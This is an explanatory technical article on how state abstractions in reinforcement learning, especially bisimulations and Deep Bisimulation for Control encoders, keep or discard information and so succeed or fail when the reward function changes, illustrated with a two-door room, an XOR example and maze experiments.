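# How state abstractions learned for one reward fail when the objective changes

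## State abstractions and why they depend on the reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The agent's raw input is often far larger than it needs. Even an image of 64 by 64 pixels in three colors holds 12,288 numbers, most of which are irrelevant to the task. Designers therefore often have the agent compress each observation into a smaller internal state and learn from that. Which details it can safely discard depends on the reward. A detail that makes no difference to one reward can be decisive for another, and an agent that has discarded it will lack information it needs when the reward changes.

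### The task as a Markov decision process

Researchers usually model such a task as a Markov decision process, or MDP:

M = (S, A, P, R, γ)

S is the set of states, each a full description of the situation at one moment, and A is the set of actions. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and these probabilities make up the task's dynamics. R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one. Compressing the states can break the Markov assumption, described in Abel's *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action.

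A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, and its value at a state is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from there on:

V^π(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | s₀ = s ]

Learning is the search for a policy with the highest value. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, define a task as a specific reward function for a given MDP. Under this definition, giving a robot a new job in the same room changes R but leaves S, A and P the same.

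### Two doors and a clock

A robot stands in a room with two doors, A and B, and a clock on the wall. *Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) uses this scene to motivate a method that compresses the state without a task reward. Suppose that each door is either open or shut and that the clock shows one of twelve hours, which gives 2 × 2 × 12 = 48 states. The robot can press a switch at door A, press a switch at door B, or wait. Pressing a switch opens that door if it is shut and shuts it if it is open. The robot earns 1 for every step that ends with door A open, and 0 otherwise.

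Two states would be enough for this job: door A open and door A shut. The best policy presses A's switch if the door is shut and otherwise waits, and neither door B nor the clock has any influence on what door A does next. A function that maps the 48 states onto these two is a state abstraction:

z = φ(s)

All the original states that φ sends to the same z form a block. Here there are two blocks of 24 states each. From the blocks one can build a smaller MDP by averaging. Give each state s in a block a weight w(s), with the weights in a block adding up to 1. The reward for taking action a in block z is then

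R_φ(z, a) = Σ w(s) R(s, a), summed over the states s in z,

and the same weighting gives the transition probabilities between blocks. While door A pays, the averaging does no harm, because all 24 states in a block have the same reward. With γ = 0.9 the best policy earns 1 on every step, worth 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 in total, on 48 states or on two.

If the reward moves to door B, the robot earns 1 for every step that ends with door B open, while the room, the switches and the clock stay the same. Each block now mixes 12 states in which B is open with 12 in which it is shut. If the states in a block are weighted equally, all three actions have the same expected reward, one half, since pressing B's switch opens the door in half of the states and shuts it in the other half.

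More practice on the two-state description doesn't help. Suppose that door B starts out open half of the time. A policy that reads only z presses B's switch without regard to B's position, so the door is open half of the time at every later step too, whatever the policy. Its value is 5, against 10 for a policy that reads door B's position. (An agent that also kept a record of its recent rewards could infer where door B stands, but then its internal state would no longer be just z.) Abel calls this gap the value loss of the abstraction:

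min over π_φ of E[ V*(s₀) − V^{π_φ}(s₀) ]

V* is the value of the best policy on the full states, and π_φ ranges over the policies that read only z. The two-state abstraction has a value loss of 0 for door A and 5 for door B. Abel points out that no learning algorithm can find a good policy if its states cannot represent one. Wang and colleagues reach the same conclusion in their version of the example, where an abstraction learned from opening door A keeps only information about door A and cannot solve the task of opening door B.

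Merging states can also break the Markov property. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Vereecken, Dickens and Russo, 2026) gives a five-state example. From the start state, action a leads to state 2a and action b leads to state 2b, and an abstraction merges 2a with 2b. Taking action a from the merged state then leads to state 3 with reward 0 if the agent arrived by action a, and to state 4 with reward 1 if it arrived by action b. The next state and reward therefore depend on how the agent reached the merged state, and no choice of weights for 2a and 2b can remove that dependence. The designer gets one of many possible approximations of the original task.

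No abstraction that omits a state variable can serve every reward, because a designer can write a reward that refers to any variable. Wang and colleagues give the example of a reward for opening door A only when the clock shows one, which makes the clock relevant. The designer must therefore choose how coarse or fine to make the abstraction. Vereecken and colleagues call one abstraction finer than another if it draws at least all the same distinctions. A finer abstraction can represent good policies for at least as many rewards, but it leaves the agent more states to learn about.

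### Learned encoders and world models

For camera images, φ is learned rather than written by hand. A neural network called an encoder learns to turn each observation into a list of numbers, the latent state. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025) describes the usual setup, in which the networks that choose actions or estimate values take the latent state as input instead of the raw observation. When a single observation is missing information, as a still image is missing speed, the encoder takes a sequence of recent observations as input.

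Many agents add a world model, a learned predictor that works on latent states:

P̂(z′ | z, a) and R̂(z, a)

The agent can plan with these predictions or train its policy on sequences the model generates, which saves trials in the real environment. But a world model cannot predict what its encoder leaves out. If the latent state contains no information about door B, the model cannot predict door B, however accurately it predicts door A.

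A learned encoder may or may not discard information about door B. The door-A reward permits merging states that differ only in door B but does not require it, since an encoder that kept all 48 states apart would predict that reward just as well. Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026) state this about their own method in *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*. Their objective trains the latent state to predict the reward and the next latent state, but has no penalty for keeping more information. The pressure to discard information comes from the encoder's output, a vector of fixed length with a fixed amount of noise, which limits how much it can carry. If an encoder has spare capacity, experiments are needed to determine how much it has kept.

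### Why designers compress

One motive for state abstraction is sample efficiency, meaning how much the agent learns from a given amount of experience. Abel uses a hallway N cells wide and M cells long with the exit at the far end. The agent's sideways position is irrelevant, so keeping only the distance along the hall cuts N × M states to M and leaves the agent less to learn. Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, work with a grid world whose states include a position, a color and a counter, the last two with d possible values each. The number of states grows with d². If the abstraction keeps only the position, the number of states does not depend on d, and planning still finds the best policy. Their algorithm keeps every variable that mattered in at least one of a set of solved tasks, but they warn that these variables may be insufficient if there are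 few solved tasks or the new task is unusual.

The other motive is robustness to irrelevant detail. An agent that learns to drive under a clear sky should not fail when clouds appear. *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction* (Zhang, McAllister and colleagues, 2020) describes encoders trained on simulated robots with natural videos playing in the background, and on a highway-driving task where the latent state became insensitive to clouds, weather and time of day. The usual alternative, training the latent state to reconstruct the whole image, uses network capacity on leaves and clouds as well as on traffic lights.

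Freed and colleagues measured how much that lowers performance. On six simulated control tasks with video backgrounds, shifting colors and a moving camera, their method reached a mean return of 701, compared with 277 for DreamerV3, a world-model agent that reconstructs its input. Because the two methods differ in more than their objective, they also put pixel reconstruction back into their own architecture, which lowered its mean return to 417. On a cube-lifting task with photographed rooms as backgrounds, they checked which frames lay closest together in latent space. For DreamerV3, 40.9% of a frame's nearest neighbors shared its background room, compared with 8.0% for their encoder and about 1.1% expected by chance.

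These gains depend a good deal on the method. In the same six-task comparison, the encoder of Zhang, McAllister and colleagues scored 68, well below DreamerV3. In *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025) tested five methods of this kind across 370 task configurations. They found that the component meant to place similar states close together added little on its own, and that simple baselines did surprisingly well. The case for discarding irrelevant detail is therefore stronger than the case for any particular method of doing so.

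The parts of a state that are irrelevant to a reward can also include things the agent controls. Luo and colleagues define a distraction as a part of the state that evolves independently of the agent's actions and does not affect the reward. The clock fits this definition, but door B does not, because the robot can open it. An abstraction made for door A can still drop both. Freed and colleagues trained an encoder on a task where a two-jointed arm must reach a target. The encoder appears to have learned that rotating the arm and the target together about the center does not change the best actions, and it placed such rotated scenes close together. This works for reaching, but a later reward for pointing the arm in one fixed direction would depend on the angle that the encoder blurs. Freed and colleagues acknowledge that a new task may depend on exactly what the encoder discarded for the old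 one, so a new reward requires training the representation again.

### What can change after training

Different changes in an agent's environment affect a state abstraction differently. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022), a survey, lists four parts of an MDP that may vary between training and testing: the starting states, the dynamics, the reward function, and the function that maps states to observations. The last three each have their own line of research.

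A change of appearance alters only the sensor readings and leaves the states, dynamics and reward the same. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (Zhang, Lyle and colleagues, 2020) studies this case, using the example of a dishwashing robot whose task is unaffected by new wallpaper in the kitchen. If someone repaints the two doors, "door A open or shut" is still the right compact state. The encoder may misread the new paint and compute φ incorrectly, but the choice of what to keep is still sound.

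A change of dynamics alters P, which can make an abstraction fail even when the reward stays the same. Suppose an electrician rewires the room so that door A opens only while door B is shut. The reward still depends only on door A, but whether door A can open now depends on door B, so the two-state description fails although the robot's job is the same. *Contextualize Me* (2022) contrasts research on changed dynamics under a fixed reward with goal-based reinforcement learning, where the goal changes the reward and the dynamics usually stay the same.

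When only the reward changes, the state a world model runs on limits how well the model can be reused. The case looks easy because everything the agent has learned about how the room works remains true. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey, traces the idea of reusing a learned model under a new reward to work by Atkeson and Santamaria in 1997.

### A missing feature or an outdated prediction

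A robot trained on door A may do badly on door B for two different reasons. Its latent state may omit the position of door B, as in the two-state example. Or the latent state may include that position, but the predictions built on it, such as the value estimates or the reward predictor, still fit the old task.

Outdated predictions can make an agent fail after the reward changes, even if it uses no state abstraction. *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues, 2022) tested three simple agents in a grid world with two goals, using a separate table entry for every state. One goal gave a reward of 4 and the other gave 2. The better goal's reward then dropped to 1, and the agents could gather new experience only near that goal. All three had performed about equally well before the change, but afterwards only one redirected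 its policy toward the goal that still gave 2. The other two mostly moved back and forth and collected no reward. One of these two updated only the value of the state it currently occupied, so the old values remained everywhere else.

The robot may keep manipulating door A or hesitate whether its prediction is outdated or its encoder is missing a feature. Training the value estimates and reward predictor further on the new reward can fix an outdated prediction without changing the encoder. This training cannot fix a missing feature, because everything downstream of the encoder receives the same input whether door B is open or shut. Fixing that requires retraining the encoder itself on observations that still show door B.

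One way to tell them apart is to hold the encoder fixed, train a new policy from scratch on the new reward with plenty of experience, and compare it with a policy that has access to the full state. If the new policy catches up, the encoder had kept the feature. If it levels off lower, as the door-B robot does at 5 out of 10, the encoder probably discarded the feature, though the feature can also survive in a form too faint or too tangled for the new policy to use.

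## Which new rewards a bisimulation abstraction can still serve

Training a new policy on a fixed encoder is one way to find out what a learned abstraction has kept. When an abstraction follows an exact mathematical rule, a proof can show which rewards it will serve without an experiment. The best-known such rule is bisimulation, which merges two states only if the agent could never tell them apart by its rewards, whatever it did next.

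### When two states are bisimilar

Bisimulation comes from the theory of concurrent processes, where it identifies processes that behave alike. Givan, Dean and Greig (2003), in *Equivalence Notions and Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, adapted it to MDPs. Divide the states into blocks. The division is a bisimulation if any two states s and t in the same block satisfy two equations for every action a and every block G:

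R(s, a) = R(t, a)

P(G | s, a) = P(G | t, a)

Here P(G | s, a) is the probability that action a takes the agent from s to a state in G. The first equation requires equal immediate rewards. The second requires equal probabilities of reaching each block, although the agent may land on different states within the block. Because the probabilities of reaching each block match, both equations apply again at every later step.

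The two-state abstraction for door A meets both conditions. In each of the 24 states with door A open, waiting or pressing B's switch gives a reward of 1 and leaves the robot in the open block, while pressing A's switch gives 0 and moves it to the shut block. Each action also gives the same reward and leads to the same block from all 24 states with door A shut.

Most MDPs have several bisimulations. Keeping all 48 states apart is one, since a state always matches itself. The coarsest bisimulation merges as many states as the two equations allow. *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, 2004) outlines a procedure that finds it. The procedure starts with all the states in one block and splits that block wherever the rewards differ. It then splits any block whose states have different chances of reaching some block, and repeats this step until no block needs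 splitting. With the door-A reward, the first split separates the states where door A is open from those where it is shut, and no further splits are needed.

Later rounds matter when a variable affects the reward only indirectly. In the rewired room, door A opens only while door B is shut. Splitting by reward now gives three blocks, because pressing A's switch while door A is shut earns the reward only if door B is also shut. The next round splits the 24 states with door A open, because shutting door A leads to a different block depending on whether door B is open. The resulting four blocks of 12 states record the positions of both doors and omit the clock.

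Givan and colleagues prove that a best policy for the reduced MDP, applied block by block, is also best for the original. Each irrelevant two-valued variable that drops out halves the number of states, so the reduced MDP can be very much smaller.

### From equal states to similar states

Bisimulation is brittle because it requires transition probabilities to match exactly. Ferns and colleagues illustrate this with a small MDP in which two states, s and t, each lead to a third state v with some probability. If no state gives a reward, all the states fall into one block. If v has a nonzero reward, s and t belong together only if their probabilities of reaching v are exactly equal. Probabilities estimated from data almost never match exactly, so s and t usually end up in separate blocks even when they are interchangeable in practice.

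Ferns and colleagues therefore replaced the yes-or-no relation with a distance, the bisimulation metric. Authors weight its two terms differently. In the form that Castro (2019), in *Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, uses, it is

d(s, t) = max over a of [ |R(s, a) − R(t, a)| + γ W(P(· | s, a), P(· | t, a)) ]

W is the Wasserstein distance, the least cost of turning one probability distribution into another when moving a unit of probability from state u to state v costs d(u, v). Since d appears on both sides, one computes it by repetition, starting from a distance of zero everywhere and applying the formula until the numbers settle. Two states end up at distance zero exactly when they are bisimilar. The distance also limits how far apart their best values can lie:

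|V*(s) − V*(t)| ≤ d(s, t)

In the room with two doors, states that differ only in door B or the clock are at distance 0. When γ = 0.9, a state with door A open and one with door A shut are at distance 10, because a robot that only waited would earn 1 more per step from the first state, a discounted total of 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. But the best policy earns 10 from either state, since it can press the switch at once. Castro gives a similar example and calls the metric pessimistic because it compares states under every action, including actions that no sensible policy would choose. This pessimism helps an agent that may later get a new reward, because it keeps apart states that have the same best value but respond differently to the agent's actions.

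A distance between states lets a designer merge those that are nearly bisimilar. In *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes*, Tao, Xu and You (2025) prove that if one state represents each cluster and no state is farther than ε from its representative, the optimal values change by at most ε / (1 − γ). This is half of an earlier bound by Zhang, McAllister and colleagues. Both bounds are for the reward that defines the metric. The distance of 0 between "B open" and "B shut" under the door-A reward therefore gives no information about a reward for door B.

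### New rewards that cost nothing

Let φ be a bisimulation for the reward R. Now replace R with a new reward R′ and leave the dynamics alone. The abstraction φ serves the new reward without loss if R′ is constant on every block for every action:

R′(s, a) = R′(t, a) whenever φ(s) = φ(t)

The second equation in the definition of bisimulation contains only the transition probabilities and the blocks, so changing the reward cannot violate it. The first equation, with R′ in place of R, is the condition just stated. The old blocks are therefore also a bisimulation for the new task, and a best policy on the blocks is again a best policy on the full states. The blocks need not be the coarsest possible for either reward.

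A reward for the room assigns a number to each combination of 48 states and 3 actions, so specifying it takes 144 numbers. A reward that qualifies is constant within each of the two door-A blocks for any given action, so it takes only 6. These rewards can still describe quite different tasks, such as keeping door A shut, switching it back and forth, or keeping it open with a small penalty for each switch press. None of them can depend on door B or the clock.

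An abstraction can still support the best policy for a reward that violates the condition. Suppose the robot earns 1 for keeping door A open and a bonus of 0.1 whenever the clock shows twelve. The reward now varies within each block, so the two-state abstraction can no longer predict it exactly. But no action affects the clock, so the best policy is unchanged and the two-state abstraction can still represent it. The reward must be constant within each block for φ to remain a bisimulation. If the designer only wants a good policy, this condition is sufficient but not necessary. Abstractions designed only to give good values or good actions can be coarser than bisimulation.

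If the new reward varies within a block in a way that matters, the designer can split the blocks further. Dean and Givan (1997), in *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, give an algorithm that accepts any starting partition of the states and finds its coarsest refinement whose blocks are consistent with the dynamics. To serve both rewards, the designer would first split the door-A blocks by the reward for door B and then run the algorithm, which gives four blocks of 12 states. But the algorithm needs a description of the original MDP, so an agent that has only the two-valued z can't run it.

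### What other rewards cost

When R′ is not constant on the blocks, the agent can still plan with block averages. Let R̄(z, a) be the average of R′(s, a) over the states in block z, and suppose that R′ never differs from its block average by more than e. Planning on the blocks then loses at most

2e / (1 − γ)

compared with the best policy on the full states.

To see why, imagine a second MDP with the same full states and the same dynamics, in which every state pays its block average R̄. Only the reward differs between the two MDPs, and by at most e per step. Any fixed policy visits the same states with the same probabilities in both, so its values in the two differ by at most

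e + γe + γ²e + … = e / (1 − γ)

In the second MDP, the averaged task, the reward is constant on every block. The best policy on the blocks, π̄, is therefore at least as good there as any other policy, including π*, the best policy for R′. Moving π* from the real task to the averaged one lowers its value by at most e / (1 − γ). Switching from π* to π̄ in the averaged task does not lower the value. Moving π̄ back to the real task lowers its value by at most another e / (1 − γ), and adding the two losses gives the bound of 2e / (1 − γ).

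The argument works with any number in place of the average. The midpoint between the lowest and highest rewards in a block gives the smallest possible e, half the range. The average can lie much nearer one end, which makes the bound larger.

Tao and colleagues prove related results with a metric that compares states across two MDPs. When only the reward changes, and by at most g, they show that the optimal values of the two MDPs differ by at most g / (1 − γ). Their general bound for a policy that is optimal in one MDP and then used in another with the same states is 2g / (1 − γ)² in this case. With γ = 0.9, that is ten times the bound from the direct argument, because the general bound also covers changes in the dynamics.

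The bound is useful when the new reward is close to one that can be defined on the blocks. Suppose the robot still earns 1 for each step that ends with door A open and now earns 0.02 more if door B is open too. Door A starts open, and door B starts open half of the time. A robot that sees both doors earns 10.2, while one that sees only door A earns 10.1, because door B is open half of the time whatever the robot does. The loss of 0.1 is within the bound, which is 0.2 for e = 0.01.

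For the reward that pays only for door B, e is 0.5 and the bound is 10. The true loss is 5, but the bound is uninformative because every policy earns between 0 and 10. Longer horizons weaken the bound further. With the discount of 0.99 that Zhang, McAllister and colleagues used in their experiments, the factor 2 / (1 − γ) grows from 20 to 200, so even with a difference of 0.01 per step, the bound allows a loss of up to 2.

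### New rewards with the same causes

Designers can rarely list the blocks of a learned encoder and check a new reward against each one. Zhang, McAllister and colleagues propose a simpler criterion based on the causal ancestors of the reward, which are the state variables that affect present or future reward, directly or through other variables. They prove in Theorem 4 that an encoder encodes information about all of these ancestors if the distances between its latent states equal the bisimulation distances between the original states.

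"Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction" concludes that a bisimulation representation will generalize to a new reward whose causal ancestors are a subset of the original reward's. The paper argues that a representation a robot learned for walking will likely work for running, because the reward still depends on forward velocity and the factors that contribute to it. The representation will not work for picking up objects, because objects are unlikely to affect a walking reward and the encoder will ignore them. The paper also tests walking encoders on standing and running.

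If two states differ only in a variable that never affects the reward, their present and future rewards are the same, so the distance between them under the bisimulation metric is zero. An encoder that reproduces the metric exactly must map both states to the same vector, which means it drops the variable even if it has spare capacity.

The claim about running needs more support, though it would hold for an abstraction that stores the value of every causal ancestor separately. Zhang, Lyle and colleagues prove that keeping all the ancestors and dropping every other variable gives a bisimulation. Their example is CartPole, a benchmark in which a cart balances a pole. The cart's position and the pole's angle are enough to predict the immediate reward, but predicting the total future reward also requires their velocities, so the abstraction must keep all four. Each block of such an abstraction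 corresponds to one setting of the ancestors, so a new reward that depends only on some of them is constant on every block, and the abstraction serves it without loss.

The coarsest bisimulation can merge more than just states that differ only outside the causal ancestors, and the metric gives distance zero to every pair it merges. The proof of Theorem 4 shows that changing a variable outside the causal ancestors leaves the distance at zero, and that changing an ancestor can make it greater than zero. It does not rule out that two states that differ in several ancestors at once are still at distance zero.

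A small example, from neither paper, shows what can then go wrong. A state consists of two bits, x and y. The agent can flip x, flip y or do nothing. The old reward is x XOR y, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. The new reward is x. Both rewards depend on the state the agent is in when it acts.

| State (x, y) | Old reward | Block under the old reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
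| (0, 0) | 0 | bits match | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | bits match | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | bits differ | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | bits differ | 1 |

Both bits are causal ancestors of the old reward, and x is the only ancestor of the new reward, so the new reward meets the subset criterion. The coarsest bisimulation for the old reward has two blocks, one where the bits match and one where they differ. The two states in each block have the same old reward, flipping either bit moves the agent to the other block, and doing nothing keeps it in its current block.

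Merging the states does not lower the best return under the old reward. With γ = 0.9 and all four states equally likely at the start, the best policy earns 10 if the bits initially differ and 9 if they match, because it must first flip a bit when they match. Its average return is 9.5 with either the four original states or the two merged ones.

The best policy for the new reward also earns 9.5 if it can read both bits, since x is 0 in half of the starting states and one flip corrects it. A policy that reads only the block earns 5. It receives the same input in a run that starts from (0, 1) as in one that starts from (1, 0), so it chooses the same actions, or the same random mixture of actions, in both. Each flip changes the same bit in both runs, so their states remain opposites, and x is always 1 in one run and 0 in the other. The same holds for runs from (0, 0) and (1, 1), so any policy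 that reads only the block earns an average of one half per step.

An encoder can satisfy the premise of Theorem 4 exactly in this example. The distance between the two blocks is 10, so a single latent number, 0 when the bits match and 10 when they differ, reproduces every bisimulation distance. Flipping x always changes that number, so in this sense the latent state contains information about x. But knowing only the number gives an even chance of guessing x correctly. The encoder preserves the effect of x on the old reward but not the value of x, which the new reward depends on.

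Rewards that depend on a relation between variables can also produce this pattern in robots, as in the two-jointed arm of Freed and colleagues. The arm's angle is a causal ancestor of the reaching reward, but it affects that reward mostly through its difference from the target's angle, so the encoder represents it imprecisely.

Walking and running could have a milder version of the problem. If a walking reward stopped rising above a certain speed, two states with different speeds above that limit would have the same immediate reward. The metric would separate them only by differences in what could happen next, such as a higher risk of falling, so it might place them close together even though a running reward would value them very differently. The subset criterion is therefore a reasonable first guess about transfer, and a sound way to predict failure when the new reward depends on a variable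 that the agent can influence and the old reward ignored. Confirming success requires checking whether any two merged states have different rewards under the new objective.

An abstraction that keeps the values of a chosen set of variables is more reliable. In *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control*, Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach (2026) choose the variables that the agent can influence, along with any others that affect how those variables change. They show that a bisimulation for a particular reward may discard some of these variables and may then fail on new rewards. An abstraction that distinguishes all their values serves every reward that depends only on them. In the room, it would keep both doors and drop the clock, so it still could not serve a reward that depends on the clock.

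### Distances tied to one policy

The metric described so far takes a maximum over all actions. Computing it exactly requires comparing every pair of states under every action, which is impossible for camera images. Castro proposed a version that considers only the behavior of one policy π, both to avoid the pessimism of the original and because many learning algorithms improve one policy step by step. Let R^π(s) be the average reward in state s when π chooses the action, and let P^π(· | s) be the resulting distribution over next states. The policy-dependent metric is

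d^π(s, t) = |R^π(s) − R^π(t)| + γ W(P^π(· | s), P^π(· | t))

If π never takes an action, that action has no effect on the distance. Castro proves that

|V^π(s) − V^π(t)| ≤ d^π(s, t)

This guarantee covers the value of π but not the value of any other policy, including the best policy for a new reward.

Let π be the best policy for the door-A reward. It presses A's switch if the door is shut and otherwise waits, earning 1 on every step from each of the 48 states. The reward term is therefore zero for every pair of states, so the distance is zero everywhere and all 48 states fall into one block. The ordinary metric put the open and shut states at distance 10 because waiting earns the reward when the door is open but not when it is shut. That difference does not affect the distance under π, because π never waits while the door is shut.

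The single block predicts the value of π correctly, but an agent that sees only this block can't carry out π, because it can't tell whether door A is open. If the door starts open half the time, the agent earns 5 instead of 10. It does equally badly when the new task is to keep door A shut, a task the two-state abstraction handles without loss. The proof for new rewards fails here because it requires blocks that are consistent with the dynamics under every action. Blocks that are consistent only under π can still give the right value of π for some new rewards, but they may lose information about what other actions would do.

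Tying the metric to a policy can also separate states that ordinary bisimulation merges. If π behaved differently at different hours, perhaps because of an accident of training, its average reward would depend on the hour, and the metric would separate states that differ only in the time on the clock. The information the metric discards therefore depends on the policy's behavior as well as on the reward.

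This affects how far Theorem 4 applies to trained encoders. The proof by Zhang, McAllister and colleagues uses the maximum over all actions, but their training loss compares rewards and predicted next states for the actions the agent took, because they found that the maximum does not scale to images. Under the policy-dependent metric, changing a causal ancestor can leave the distance at zero, as it does with door A and the best policy. Complete collapse is unlikely in their setup, because the training data include actions from earlier and worse policies, and the error in the agent's value estimates also trains the encoder. But the theorem does not guarantee which ancestors the encoder will keep.

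Collapse is more likely when rewards are rare. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric*, cite a result that the largest distance between any two states is at most a constant, 1 / (1 − γ) in the weighting used here, times the largest difference in average reward under the policy. If the policy never reaches a reward, that difference is zero, and so is every distance. Training then pushes the encoder to represent all states as the same.

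Liang and colleagues replace the observed reward difference with the difference between two samples from a learned reward predictor whose output always has some randomness. They prove that this keeps the expected spread of distances above zero even where every reward is zero, which prevents the collapse. But the added distance comes from the predictor's uncertainty about the current reward, so it does not specifically train the encoder to keep the features that a different reward would need.

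## Learned bisimulation encoders tested on new rewards

The proofs about new rewards apply to exact bisimulations, but a neural network trained on camera images only approximates one. Its training uses sampled actions, a learned dynamics model and several losses at once, so only experiments can show what information it keeps. The two most relevant experiments both use Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC), which Zhang, McAllister and colleagues introduced alongside their theorem on causal ancestors.

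### Where the reward enters the DBC loss

DBC turns each observation s into a latent state z = φ(s) of 50 numbers. The agent stores the steps it takes, draws a random batch of them, and pairs each step in the batch with another. For a pair i and j, training adjusts the encoder to reduce

J(φ) = ( ‖z_i − z_j‖₁ − |r_i − r_j| − γ W₂( P̂(· | z̄_i, a_i), P̂(· | z̄_j, a_j) ) )²

‖z_i − z_j‖₁ is the distance between the two latent states, computed as the sum of the absolute differences between their coordinates. |r_i − r_j| is the difference between the rewards the agent received on the two steps. P̂ is a learned dynamics model that predicts the next latent state as a Gaussian distribution. W₂ measures the distance between the two predictions, using a variant of the Wasserstein distance that has a simple formula for Gaussians. The bars over z mean that training treats this predicted distance as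 a fixed number. The reward difference and the predicted distance add up to a target, and training adjusts the encoder so that the distance between z_i and z_j matches this target.

In the room with two doors, suppose the reward is for door A and γ is 0.9. Take two states that differ only in door B, and suppose the untrained encoder places them 4 apart. The robot waits in both, so the rewards are equal. Door B stays as it is, so the model predicts next latent states that are also about 4 apart. The target distance is 0 + 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, and the encoder moves the states closer together. The next target is about 3.24, and the distance keeps shrinking toward zero. For two states that differ in door A, the rewards differ by 1 when the robot waits, so the distance settles where d = 1 + 0.9d, which gives d = 10. Only a difference in reward keeps states apart permanently, and door B never affects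 the reward.

The pressure on door B is weak, however. Each round of this process multiplies the distance by γ, so with the γ of 0.99 that Zhang, McAllister and colleagues used, the distance takes about 69 rounds to halve. The pressure also doesn't depend on a shortage of space. A two-legged walking robot in their simulations has a physical state of 18 numbers, which would fit into the encoder's 50.

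Two other losses also change the encoder. One is the error of the critic, the network that estimates the value of each action. Its training target contains the reward, so the reward shapes the latent state through the critic too. The other is the error of the dynamics model, which favors latent states whose successors are easy to predict. According to Luo and colleagues, the public code also includes a reward-prediction loss. If one of these losses uses a feature, the encoder can keep it even when the distance loss would remove it.

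### From walking to standing and running

Zhang, McAllister and colleagues trained a DBC encoder on a task in which a simulated two-legged robot must walk forward while colored circles drift across the background. They then froze the encoder and trained new policies on its output, one for standing and one for running. They concluded from learning curves over 10 random seeds that the representation was sufficient for the new rewards.

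This is a frozen-encoder test, but an easy one. The tasks use simulated robots from the DeepMind Control Suite, and all three reward keeping the torso upright and above a minimum height. Walking adds a bonus for forward speed that stops growing at 1 meter per second, and running adds a similar bonus that stops growing at 8 meters per second. A policy for any of the three needs the angles of the torso and legs, the height of the torso, and the speed of each part. Training an encoder on walking should therefore not cause it to drop any of this information.

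Because the walking reward stops growing above a certain speed, the encoder could have failed to distinguish higher speeds that earn different rewards for running. If the frozen encoder was good enough for running, any such loss of detail did little harm. A reward for stopping at a marked spot on the ground would have been a harder test. The walking reward doesn't depend on the robot's position, so the encoder doesn't need to represent it. Zhang, McAllister and colleagues did not test their prediction that a walking encoder will fail at picking up objects.

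The result also doesn't establish which part of the training kept the body variables, because both the critic's error and the distance loss trained the encoder. It is unclear how far the result carries over to other implementations. When Luo and colleagues trained DBC directly on running, using noisy lists of numbers instead of images, it scored about 24 out of a possible 1,000. Soft actor-critic, the reinforcement-learning algorithm DBC builds on, scored about 635 without any distance loss. Adding layer normalization, a standard rescaling of a network's internal values, raised DBC's score to 343.

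### A maze reward that ignores one coordinate

Bastankhah and colleagues ran an experiment in which the reward does make a variable less relevant. They used the DBC code on a two-dimensional maze where the agent observes its coordinates x and y along with five numbers of random noise. They trained encoders with two different rewards. The goal reward is the negative distance to the point (10, 10), so it depends on both coordinates. The x-only reward is

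−| x − x_target |

and pays the agent for reaching the right x anywhere in the maze. To measure what an encoder had kept, they varied one input at a time, held the others fixed, and recorded how much the latent state changed.

With the goal reward and noise redrawn at every step, the latent state responded far more to x and y than to the noise. When the reward depended only on x, the latent state became much less sensitive to y. The maze was otherwise unchanged, so this is direct evidence that the reward determines which of the agent's own coordinates a trained DBC encoder represents strongly. Bastankhah and colleagues conclude that bisimulation is better suited to a known, fixed reward than to general pretraining for unknown tasks.

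The result doesn't show that an agent would fail on a new reward. A latent state that changes little with y may still contain y, and a new policy network could learn to amplify the small differences. Theory doesn't predict that y should vanish either. If walls block some routes, y affects how quickly the agent can reach the right x, which makes it a causal ancestor of the x-only reward. Bastankhah and colleagues did not freeze either DBC encoder and train a new policy on it, though they ran that kind of test on the encoders from their own reward-free method.

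### Noise that the encoder keeps

In the same maze, Bastankhah and colleagues replaced the fresh noise with noise correlated over time, so that its current value helps to predict its next one. This noise still has no effect on the reward or the agent's movement, and the coarsest bisimulation ignores it. The DBC encoder nevertheless became much more sensitive to the noise, which bisimulation theory does not predict.

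They trace this to the dynamics model. When the noise is fresh at every step, two states that differ only in noise lead to the same predicted distribution, so the target distance is zero. When the noise is correlated, the model predicts different future noise for the two states, and the target stays large. They checked this by measuring how much the model's predictions varied with the noise, and the pattern closely matched the encoder's. In the exact metric, repeated discounting would still shrink the distance to zero, but the trained encoder did not reach zero. Bastankhah and colleagues note that DBC does not guarantee the coarsest bisimulation in practice.

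Like correlated noise, door B persists from step to step, because it stays open or shut until the robot presses its switch. A DBC encoder trained on door A might therefore retain some trace of door B. But the y coordinate of the maze also persists, and the encoder's sensitivity to it fell sharply under the x-only reward. Persistence makes the encoder more likely to retain a feature but does not guarantee it.

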